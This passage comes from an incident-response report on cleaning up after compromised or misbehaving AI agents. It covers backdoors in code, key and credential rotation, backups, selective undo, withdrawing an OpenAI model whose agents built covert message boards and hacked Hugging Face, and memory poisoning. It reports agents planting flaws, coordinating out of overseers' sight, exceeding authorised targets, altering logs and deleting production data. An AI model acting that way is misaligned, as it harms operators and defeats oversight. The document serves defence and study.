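At these rates, Lily would raise about 10 false alarms on 5,000 safe commits, which a team could investigate in a few days. The detection rate for commits is less certain because it comes from only 13 backdoors. Lily compares each version with an older one, so it can't find a backdoor that both contain. An operator would have to start from a release that predates the agent's access, and should use test inputs from that time too, in case the agent has altered later ones.

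Lily would probably miss many of the attacks in *PRWeaver*. A missing permission check lets the wrong person read a record, but the program makes the same requests to the operating system as it does for the right person. This is a logic bug, which means that the software breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best, so a company may not need an elaborate system.

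An AI search for flaws of any kind will produce a long list. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Nearly all of these are presumably accidental, but a planted flaw can look exactly like an accidental one. Staff should repair both kinds, and they need to consider intent only when deciding whether to search for more.

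Recent evidence on how well people find deliberate flaws is scarcer. Kokkonis and colleagues write that luck and manual inspection stopped the known attempts to put backdoors into widely used open-source projects. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other attempts succeeded.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof can rule out a whole class of flaw for every possible input, which neither a reviewer nor a test can do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic and its partner Theorem released in October 2026. They started from existing tests that feed random inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. Claude then proved that the compiled test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a built-in check),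 on any input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

Operators don't have to trust whoever wrote such a proof. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof checker whose small core verifies every step. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts their length at a billion lines, far more than people could read, but they don't need to. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. The checker will also reject an invalid proof from a model that is trying to deceive. If an agent suspected of planting backdoors supplies a valid proof that its code never crashes, the code never crashes under the conditions in the proof.

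The checker must be known-good. Keles notes that when people discuss new proofs in Lean, a similar system, they now consider whether a model could have exploited a flaw in the checker. An operator can reduce this risk by running the proof through a copy of the checker that the agent never reached, and through a second, independently written checker if one exists.

When a proof covers the compiled program, the operator also doesn't have to trust the compiler. If an altered compiler had inserted code that could crash one of these programs, the proof would have failed. But Anthropic's proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V processors, and most company servers use other types. The program on those servers is a different file from the one in the proof, so the operator still has to trust the compiler that made it.

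The proofs also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. They cover 239 test entry points rather than everything each library can do. Claude patched bugs in some of the libraries, and the proofs for those libraries cover the patched code, which users may not have installed.

The larger limitation for an operator is that a proof covers only the property it was written for. A login program with a secret second password could easily be proved never to crash. To rule out the second password, someone has to state a stricter rule, such as "the program accepts a login only if the password matches the one stored for that account". A program with a second password would break this rule, so no valid proof could exist. But an agent that had added an extra account to the stored list could still log in without breaking the rule.

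Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right rules and assumptions. After an incident, staff should write these themselves or use ones written before the agent arrived, because an agent that chose the rule could choose one that its backdoor satisfies. Staff can feasibly do this for a password check or a payment calculation, so proof is most useful for the small critical parts they have decided to rewrite. Keles doubts that it is feasible for user-facing software, such as a screen layout, where no precise definition of correct behaviour exists.

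## Rebuilding systems, credentials and data from known-good sources

Once staff have decided which source code to trust, they can build new systems from it and retire the old ones. This takes more work than deleting the changes they have found, but it also removes the changes they haven't found. Kim (2014) says in *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* that recovering by hand takes days or weeks, with "no conclusive guarantee" that every trace is gone. Drawing on the July 2026 incident, SANS adds that rebuilding sometimes has to be quicker than investigating when the attacker is automated.

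A rebuild can fail if something on the old systems can reach the new ones. A stolen key that opened an old server may also open its replacement, so the order of the work matters.

### The order of work

CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* explains how to remove intruders who spread from SolarWinds' Orion software into the rest of a network. It covers preparation, eviction and follow-up, and tells agencies to complete the eviction steps fully and in the order listed. The instructions are for Windows networks and Microsoft's cloud services, but most of the reasoning applies to other systems. The order below adapts them to cleaning up after an agent.

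| Step | What staff do | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence | Copy logs, memory and disks to storage the agent cannot reach | Later steps destroy evidence |
| 2. Cut access everywhere at once | Stop the agents, disconnect the network and disable suspect accounts | An intruder who loses one route can use another to create more |
| 3. Build a clean management environment | Install a few computers from trusted media and use them only for administration | A compromised computer could record new passwords as staff enter them |
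| 4. Replace signing keys and identity systems | Make every server stop accepting the old keys | Anyone with an old key could log in to the new machines |
| 5. Rebuild machines, then replace the remaining passwords | Reinstall from known-good images | A compromised machine could leak a new password |
| 6. Restore data | Load checked backups onto the new machines | A program left on an old machine could alter the data again |
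| 7. Reconnect | Restore outside connections after checking each earlier step | Outsiders can then try anything that staff missed |
| 8. Watch | Look for attempts to use old accounts and keys | Some leftovers become visible only when someone uses them |

AWS advises customers to take a snapshot of a compromised server's disk before deleting the server if they need it for an investigation. If an agent is still doing damage, staff may not have time to copy everything before they cut its access. They can save the logs and memory first, since those are the easiest to lose.

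CISA's guidance puts most of the investigation before the eviction, so that staff know which routes to close together. This is harder to justify with an agent, which can do a lot of damage during the investigation. An operator that can stop its own agents should do so immediately and work out the full extent of the compromise afterwards. The guidance also has staff set up dedicated administration computers after reinstalling machines. Setting them up before the reinstallation is safer if the agent may have reached the administrators' own computers.

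When staff decide which machines to rebuild, CISA tells them to treat every credential found on a compromised machine as at risk, and every system later accessed from those accounts as compromised. If a build server held ten keys and someone used each of them to log in to ten other machines, staff would have 100 more machines to consider. CISA recommends reinstalling any machine that the intruder altered, but says this may be unnecessary if the intruder only read data. Staff often cannot show that an agent with write access only read data, so they should usually reinstall.

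All this disrupts operations. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* warns executives that evicting the intruder will require disconnecting the network from the internet for several days. In 2025, CISA released a free tool, developed by MITRE, that matches an intruder's known techniques with countermeasures. CISA's Jermaine Roebuck said organisations had struggled to identify the right steps and their order. The tool lists 152 countermeasures, such as rebuilding a compromised machine or replacing the tokens that programs use in a Kubernetes cluster. None is specific to AI agents, so an operator would have to add steps for things like an agent's stored notes.

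### Why a stolen signing key outlasts every password change

When a user logs in with a password, the login system usually issues a token, a short message that contains the user's name, permissions and an expiry time and is signed with the system's signing key. Other servers check the signature and expiry time but never receive the password.

Someone who has stolen the signing key can forge tokens without a password, as agents did in July 2026. Even after staff change a user's password, servers outside the login system will accept forged tokens for that user until staff make them reject the stolen key.

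The hacking group Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key in May and June 2023 to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, explains why the key still worked. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced these keys by hand, and they stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys.

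The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. According to Microsoft (2023), the developers of its mail system wrongly assumed that a software library would check which kind of account a key was for. The mail system therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key as valid for business and government email.

The US State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or compromised users' devices. Resetting passwords, a natural response to either, would not have stopped the forged tokens. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. By 27 June it had also cleared stored login data from other systems, because a server that has stored an earlier approval may keep accepting it.

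Almost immediately, Microsoft saw the group start sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes. This is unusually good evidence that the eviction worked, because an intruder who still had a working key would have had little reason to phish.

However, Microsoft never found out how the group obtained the key, despite investigating 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it published a theory that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that it had found no such crash dump, but did not correct the public statement until March 2024. The Board considers it unresolved whether the group also took other keys. Replacing a key stops an intruder from using the old one, but they could steal the new one in the same way if the weakness that exposed the first remains. An operator should therefore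 create the new key in the clean management environment and keep it inaccessible to any machine that staff have not yet rebuilt.

### Resetting a Windows domain's master account twice

Many companies manage their Windows computers and accounts as a group called a domain. Each domain has an account named krbtgt, which no person uses. A key derived from its password protects the tickets that prove who has logged in. An intruder who steals the key can forge a "golden ticket" for any user in the domain.

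Changing the krbtgt password once does not stop the forgeries. Shaikh and Garg, two Microsoft engineers, explain that the domain accepts tickets made with either of the account's two most recent passwords, which lets people who are already logged in keep working after a reset.

| Stage | Passwords the domain accepts | Ticket forged with the stolen password |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reset | The stolen password | Works |
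| After one reset | New password A and the stolen password | Works |
| After two resets | New password B and new password A | Fails |

Staff should wait at least ten hours between the two KRBTGT password resets. Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* gives a ticket's default maximum lifetime as ten hours, so tickets made with the old password should have expired by then. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) adds that the wait gives the new password time to reach every server that needs it. Anyone who stole the old password can still forge tickets during the wait.

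Shaikh and Garg write that the reset typically takes place "after ensuring all back doors are closed", but CISA puts it immediately after disconnecting the network from the internet, and has staff remove known malware while they wait. CISA's sequence makes sense if the intruder is outside the company, because the disconnection stops the intruder from using forged tickets in the meantime.

Disconnection would not remove an agent running on the company's own servers. If the agent controlled one of the servers that hold the domain's accounts, it could steal password A between the resets, and the domain would still accept A after the second reset. Staff should therefore stop the agents and rebuild those servers before relying on the resets. If they reset the password earlier to limit the damage, they should repeat both resets after the rebuild.

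### The four credentials that Cloudflare missed

In October 2023, intruders broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and used a stolen token to enter Cloudflare's Okta account. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that real-time detection and a prompt response had contained the incident.

The intruders had also obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. The company meant to replace them all but missed one access token and three service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than people. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) explains that staff mistakenly believed these were unused. But even an unused credential works until someone disables it, and deleting it is easier than replacing one that a program needs.

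| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 November | An intruder starts testing the credentials |
| 15 November | The intruder enters Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database |
| 16 November | The intruder creates an account that looks like an ordinary employee's |
| 22 November | The intruder installs Sliver, a remote-control program, and gets into the source code system |
| 23 November, 16:00 | An alert reports a service account added to an administrator group |
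| 23 November, 16:35 | Staff disable the service account |
| 23 November, 17:23 | Staff find and disable the account the intruder created |
| 24 November, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder |
| 24 November, 11:59 | Staff remove Sliver |

The intruder had created the extra account as a backup in case Cloudflare disabled the service account, and it kept working for 48 minutes after the service account was disabled. The intruder was still active more than 17 hours after staff disabled both accounts. Cloudflare's team acted fast, but they closed each access route only as they found it.

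The intruder opened tickets about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta break-in. An agent with access to a company's ticket system could likewise read the plan for its own removal. Staff should keep that plan in the clean management environment, or at least somewhere the agent has never had access to.

Cloudflare believed that the intruder had reached only the wiki, the bug database, the source code system and the server they ran on. But the intruder had searched for information about how the company's global network worked, and Prince and colleagues wanted to prevent a return even if staff had overlooked something in the logs. On 27 November the company assigned a large part of its technical staff to a project called Code Red. Before the main effort ended on 5 January, they

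- replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 in all;
- examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion;
- reimaged and restarted every machine in the global network;
- searched for leftover accounts and for secrets stored in source code and tickets.

The intruder had also tried and failed to get into a server at a new data centre in São Paulo. Cloudflare returned the equipment there to its manufacturers and replaced it, even though their specialists found nothing wrong. The site was not yet in use, so this was probably much less disruptive than replacing equipment in a working data centre.

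CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. That is reassuring, but both investigations depended on evidence left in the logs and on the machines. The replacements are stronger evidence of eradication because they did not depend on either team's search. Replacing every production credential in November was also better than the approach in October, when staff had to judge which leaked credentials were still in use and got four wrong.

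### How likely a complete replacement is

Replacing every credential still requires a complete list and no mistakes. If staff have *n* credentials to replace and a probability *m* of missing each one, and the mistakes are independent, the probability that they miss none is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

With 5,000 credentials and a 0.1 per cent chance of missing each, staff would miss five on average, and their chance of missing none would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Cloudflare missed four out of thousands, so 0.1 per cent is a realistic figure for a capable security team.

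| Credentials to replace | Chance of missing none, if staff miss 0.1% | Chance of missing none, if staff miss 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 956, the number of secrets agents read at OpenAI | 38% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of missing none of 5,000 credentials, staff could miss only about one in 47,000. Few manual processes are that reliable. Mistakes are rarely independent, however. Cloudflare missed all four credentials for the same reason, and a team that forgets one system may miss every password on it. Such clustering makes a perfect result somewhat more likely than the formula suggests, but a failure may leave a whole group of credentials working.

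Methods that don't need a complete list of credentials are better. When staff replace a signing key and every server stops accepting the old one, all tokens signed with the old key fail, including those nobody knew about. CISA similarly tells agencies to revoke all existing Microsoft 365 tokens. For service accounts, staff can disable every account and restore only those somebody asks for. A forgotten account then causes an outage that people will report, instead of leaving a way in that they may never notice.

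Some systems cannot tolerate that, so a hospital or a payment company may have to replace credentials in stages. After replacing each credential, staff can try the old one to confirm that it no longer works. Practice also helps, and SANS advises security teams to find out how long it would take to replace every credential and when they last did it for real rather than on paper.

### Backups that an agent can reach

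Staff can rebuild a program from its source code, but customer orders and research results exist only as data. If an agent damages that data, the operator needs a copy that the agent could not also have damaged.

Coding agents have repeatedly deleted data by accident in 2026, testing whether it could be restored from known-good sources. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker.

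In February, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Fortune (2026) reports that a set-up mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. The agent erased the live site, including a database with two and a half years of students' course records. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that all the automated snapshots disappeared too. AWS staff restored the database in about 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for a higher level of support.

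In April, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab for PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, explains that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a token on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the Railway account, and the agent used it to delete the volume that stored the database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same volume, so one request removed both. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the newest backup the company could recover was three months old.

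Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. The company had kept copies at another site in case of disasters such as a data centre failure, and the agent's token could not reach them. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay before any deletion becomes final.

A customer should not count on this kind of rescue. Another Railway customer accidentally deleted the contents of a database and asked for the same help in a support discussion titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards had covered the deletion of a whole volume.

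Other owners had mixed luck:

- In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it, and backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports.
- In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of a Swedish programme. The backup system had failed, so editors had to start again from the raw footage. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.
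- In November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, the professor recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

Cross also describes a case in September in which Claude Code deleted roughly 48,000 files in 103 seconds, too fast to expect anyone to notice and intervene.

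The most useful protection is an immutable or offline copy. An immutable copy cannot be changed or deleted until a set date, even by an administrator, and an offline copy has no connection to the network. Operators should keep immutable copies in a separate account with its own credentials, because an agent that controls the main account might be able to close that account or shorten the protection period for future backups. They should also practise restoring the data, since a backup system can fail without anyone noticing.

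These copies protect against later changes, but an immutable backup also preserves any changes an agent made before the backup. A 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within two days. Accidental deletions are usually obvious, but an extra administrator in a table of users may go unnoticed for months.

### Choosing a restore point

Staff restoring a database have to decide how far back to go. An older backup is less likely to contain the agent's changes but loses more legitimate work. The choice is easy if staff know when the tampering began, but often they know only when the agent first had access and when it made the earliest change they have found.

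Suppose an agent received access 40 days ago, and the first known tampering took place 10 days ago. Staff think there is a 50 per cent chance that this was the first tampering. They spread the other 50 per cent evenly over the 30 days before it.

| Age of backup | Chance that it contains tampering | Legitimate work lost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 100% | 7 days |
| 14 days | 43% | 14 days |
| 21 days | 32% | 21 days |
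| 30 days | 17% | 30 days |
| 60 days | 0% | 60 days |

Only the 60-day-old copy is known-good, because it is the only one that predates the agent's access. In this example, the 14-day-old copy has a nearly 50% chance of having been tampered with, even though it is older than the first known change.

The backup schedule determines which dates staff can restore from. Railway's *Backups* describes a schedule that keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If staff discover a problem two months after it began, only monthly copies from before it remain, and after three months there may be none. An operator that gives an agent long-term write access should therefore make a backup just before the agent starts and keep it for as long as the agent is in use.

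Staff can restore different kinds of data from different dates. They could take user accounts and permissions from the oldest copy, since an agent could use these to get back in and they usually change slowly. They could take customer orders from the latest copy, because a false order is a nuisance but rarely gives anyone access. They can then review the differences between the old and new versions of the sensitive tables, which may amount to a few hundred entries in a database of millions. If the database contains small programs that run automatically when data changes, staff should restore those from reviewed source code rather than from the backup.

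### Undoing only the bad actions

Selective undo tries to remove only the bad changes and whatever followed from them.

Suppose an agent wrongly changes a product's price from $10 to $1. A customer then orders five, for a total of $5, and an employee corrects a phone number. To undo the agent's change, the system restores the price to $10 and runs the order again, which gives a total of $50. It leaves the phone number alone because the correction did not depend on the price. Restoring a backup from before the agent's change would have lost both the order and the correction.

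Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, built a system called Retro that does this for a whole Linux computer. In normal use, it saves regular copies of the files and records which program read or changed what. After an intrusion, it works as follows:

1. An administrator identifies the intruder's first action.
2. Retro returns the files which that action changed to an earlier state.
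3. It finds later actions that used those files, and runs them again if their inputs are now different.
4. It repeats this for anything that the repeated actions affected.

The check in step 3 saves a lot of work. If an intruder adds an account to the password file, every later login reads that file, but Alice's login uses only her own entry. Retro detects that her entry is unchanged, so it does not repeat her session.

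In tests on ten attacks, two of which came from real intruders, Retro repaired six without help. In two more, someone only had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the last two the user had to redo some work by hand. Retro slowed programs by 35 to 127 per cent on a single processor core and recorded between 4 and 150 gigabytes a day. At those rates, a 2-terabyte disk would allow recovery from attacks up to about a year old on a conference website, but only two weeks old on the busiest machine.

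In the difficult attack most similar to an agent clean-up, the intruder had replaced the program that handles remote logins. Every later session depended on it, so Retro required the administrator to redo them all. Kim and colleagues admit that this would not be practical on a real system. Similarly, if an agent has maintained a company's central scripts for six months, nearly everything the company did in that time may depend on the agent's work.

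Retro also assumes that the intruder has not altered the kernel or the logs. Agents had broken that assumption on OpenAI's package server by 19 July. Retro also needs an administrator to identify the bad action, but when an agent had permission for everything it did, staff are often still trying to work out which action that was. Its records would still be valuable after an agent incident because they could show which files a suspicious change had affected. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich) describes an early prototype that follows these effects from one machine to another.

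No system of this kind can take back an email or a payment. In the example, the customer has already paid $5, and someone has to decide whether to ask for the other $45. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several new recovery systems for agents and finds that effects on outside services must still be handled separately in all of them. One of them, Planarian, records an opposite action for each remote change, such as a refund for a payment, but this works only if such an action exists and succeeds. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that rollback is the rarest capability in these systems, and even rarer for outside effects.

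An agent may do harm when it tries to repair its own work, even though it knows the task. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined what agents did when their code failed after making some of its intended changes. In 30 of the 143 cases with a clear outcome, harm remained when the run finished. The paper estimates a rate of about 25 per cent after adjusting for how the sample was chosen. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something the agent had already done, and the others deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. These agents were trying to complete ordinary tasks, so an operator who suspects deliberate tampering has even more reason to give the repairs to someone else.

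### Reconnecting and watching

CISA wants staff to confirm that every step is complete on every machine and account before they reconnect the network, and to keep unfinished machines off it. Staff should also report the remaining risk to senior leaders, whose confidence in the work determines when the network goes back online. This leaves the decision to people who can weigh the harm of more downtime against the chance that staff missed something.

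Once the network is back, CISA advises staff to monitor failed logins that follow the password changes. Many will come from forgotten programs that still use an old password. But an attempt to use an old credential from an unfamiliar address shows that someone has a copy and that the replacement worked. Staff can also plant decoy credentials that no legitimate program uses. SANS expects these to work particularly well against agents, because an automated attacker tries credentials quickly and indiscriminately, while a careful person might leave the decoys alone.

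CISA's plan sets aside 60 days after eviction to bring administrator accounts under tighter control. Monitoring for at least that long would be sensible. At Cloudflare, 27 days passed between the Okta break-in and the first recorded attempt to use credentials the company had failed to rotate. The intruders who left a backdoor on a US agency's Cisco firewall waited about six months before using it to return.

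## The model itself: weights, training data and memory

Even after staff have rebuilt the servers, replaced the keys and restored the data, restarting the same agent brings back the same weights and perhaps notes from its earlier sessions. Ordinary incident response does not include checking the weights or the notes.

### How OpenAI withdrew its research model

By 23 July 2026, OpenAI staff had reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, and the company had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which had seen little traffic. OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the "available copies" from their original locations and began to replace the encryption keys.

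The late discovery resembles Cloudflare's failure to catch four credentials. Developers save many checkpoints during training, and researchers copy them for experiments. A search for running jobs finds the copies in use first. Replacing the encryption keys is a useful backstop. If every copy is encrypted and staff withdraw the old key, a forgotten copy becomes unusable unless somebody has already decrypted it.

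Models derived from the research model are harder to trace. A model can be derived from another by starting from the same weights or by training on text the other model generated. OpenAI doesn't say which of these it counted as derivative. METR did not examine whether the research model would eventually have been used to develop production models, for example by generating their training data.

Keeping the weights instead of deleting them preserved evidence, but blocking access to them limited the investigation. METR could not question the model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

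### What training contributed to the return on 8 July

OpenAI had trained the research model while the old message board was open, so the model may have learned the trick during training and repeated it. The published evidence supports part of this explanation.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents could use the message board and reach the internet while the model was in training | Documented |
| Training rewarded some cheating and some unauthorised collaboration | Documented in OpenAI's review of training records |
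| Serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during training | Documented for one training run that contributed to the model |
| Training made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model | OpenAI's inference, which it calls likely |
| Without that training, the agents would not have returned | Untested in the published work |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that training "may have contributed" to the agents' hacking techniques.

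METR's account of how the main message board began fits more than one explanation. The agent that started it did not know that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier. It noticed that it could create folders on the package server, and took another seven hours to realise that folder names could carry messages. An agent repeating a memorised trick would probably have been quicker, but a learned tendency to look for other agents could still explain why the idea occurred to it. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had a general tendency to improvise message boards.

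A direct test would run a checkpoint from before the first board message on 12 May and a later checkpoint on the same tasks, in identical isolated environments. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports such a comparison. The later checkpoint would be more capable in general, so even a clear difference would need careful interpretation.

### Testing a replacement model

Withdrawing one model does little if its replacement behaves the same way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", a behavior not limited to one set of weights.

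After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, while the newer Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

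Zero failures in testing is not enough, because a model that never fails in 300 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1 per cent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Among 20,000 agents, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 20 failures, and a single agent started the main message board.

The result also depends on what surrounds the model. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold, with no change to its weights, when the company added the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Staff should therefore test the model with the exact instructions and software they plan to use, and test it again if they change the instructions.

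### How a stored note steers later sessions

Many agents save facts and instructions between sessions. They may use a database, summaries of earlier work or instruction files, which are text files that an agent reads whenever it starts work on a project. A harmful entry can work like a backdoor without any change to the weights.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process with two steps. After session *t*, the system updates its memory:

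Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here, Mₜ is the memory after the session, τₜ is the record of what happened in it, and U is whatever procedure the system uses to save information. Before each session, the system retrieves entries that seem relevant to the user's request, xₜ:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Suppose an agent reads a poisoned web page in session 3. The page is now part of τ₃, so its instruction may enter M₃. The system may then retrieve the instruction in session 4, where it affects the agent's work and therefore the next update. Deleting the web page after session 3 doesn't remove the instruction from M₃, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything more.

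The saved version may look harmless because an agent rewrites what it reads in its own words, which makes the note resemble its ordinary memories (*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, 2026). An agent can also create a harmful entry by leaving something out. In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a document contains payment instructions valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the instructions without the date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

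### Incidents and experiments

In the July incident, one agent's notes guided another agent's work. About ten hours after the main message board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. According to METR, the new agent decided not to inspect one piece of source code because the founder had already inspected it. The new agent later directed hundreds of agents.

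Agents also treated unverified messages as permission. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. An agent that finds such a message weeks later could respond the same way.

Deleting the notes did not end the behaviour. The 6 July rebuild erased the old board, but within three hours of the first message on the new main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

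Outside OpenAI, most of the evidence comes from demonstrations. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document could cause Google's Gemini to save false memories about its user. The following month, the company Pillar Security showed that hidden text in the instruction files for coding assistants could make the assistants add unwanted code. A human reading the files would not see this text. Because the files are part of the project, anyone who copies the project also copies the hidden instructions.

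Companies have also tried to influence assistants' memories for commercial gain. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026), Microsoft reported more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies that told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source. Many of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which attackers got malicious entries into one model's memory in up to 99.8 per cent of attempts. When an agent later retrieved such an entry, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of tests.

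Chen and colleagues followed 310 cases from the first session to the attempted repair, using 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2 per cent of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3 per cent. When given a neutral request that did not identify the malicious entry, the agents removed or corrected it without losing the useful memories in 56.1 per cent of the poisoned cases. The researchers checked the stored memory rather than relying on what the agents said they had deleted. The choice of memory system changed the repair rate by as much as 41 percentage points, so operators should test their own system before they have to rely on it.

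### Clearing an agent's memory

The simplest remedy is to delete everything. This is more practical for an agent's memory than for a customer database, because an agent can usually still do its job without old notes, though less efficiently. Staff have to include all the places where notes may be:

| Place | How to clear it |
|---|---|
| Instruction files in a code repository | Restore the version from before the agent had access and review later edits |
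| Instruction and settings files on individual computers | Reinstall the computer without copying the old user profile |
| Memory database | Empty it, restore an old copy or remove entries by source |
| Summaries of earlier sessions | Delete them and write new ones from trusted records |
| Notes in shared systems | Delete them and search other systems that agents could write to |

If the memory is too valuable to lose, staff need a way to choose what to remove. *memorywire* (2026) reports a comparison of seven methods on a memory with 30 poisoned entries. The score combined the share of poison removed (ER), the share of useful memory kept (UR) and resistance to the poison reappearing (RR):

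score = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

The score is zero both for deleting everything, which makes UR zero, and for doing nothing, which makes ER zero. The best method, removing every entry that came from an untrusted source, scored 0.64. A set of detectors for suspicious content scored only 0.036. They search for known attack patterns and leaked secrets, so they miss plausible false statements. Removal by source failed on entries entangled with useful ones, and it requires the system to have recorded each entry's source in a form the agent could not edit.

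Marking a memory entry as invalid may not stop an agent from acting on it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. No system enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one first in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. A check for entries from outsiders would have missed these policies because they were ordinary policies that had become outdated. After a clean-up, staff should query the memory as the agent would and confirm that it does not return the old entry.

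*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories while reinforcing useful ones. This is a poor fit for eradication, because a weakened entry remains in memory until it has faded completely. It may suit an agent in daily use, where some suspicions will be mistaken.

### Revoking suspect entries and replaying the rest

Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, applies the idea behind Retro, the selective undo system for Linux, to an agent's memory. The system records which earlier items each memory came from. Once someone identifies a suspicious item, it works as follows:

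1. It revokes every stored memory that descends from that item, directly or through other memories.
2. It repeats the steps that wrote those memories, without the suspicious input.
3. If it cannot repeat them safely, it restores an earlier copy of the whole memory and repeats everything since.

In one test, an agent read a travel document that told it to consult a restricted file. It saved that instruction along with a useful fact about expenses. Recovery revoked four memories and repeated two writing steps. The agent then stopped opening the restricted file but still remembered the expenses fact.

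The main experiment used eight series of tasks, each with four sessions: one to plant the instruction, one for ordinary work, one to see whether the attack still worked, and one to see whether the agent remembered useful facts. Uyar tried two kinds of memory, an open and a stealthy version of the attack, and six methods, which made 192 runs. The results for the open attack were:

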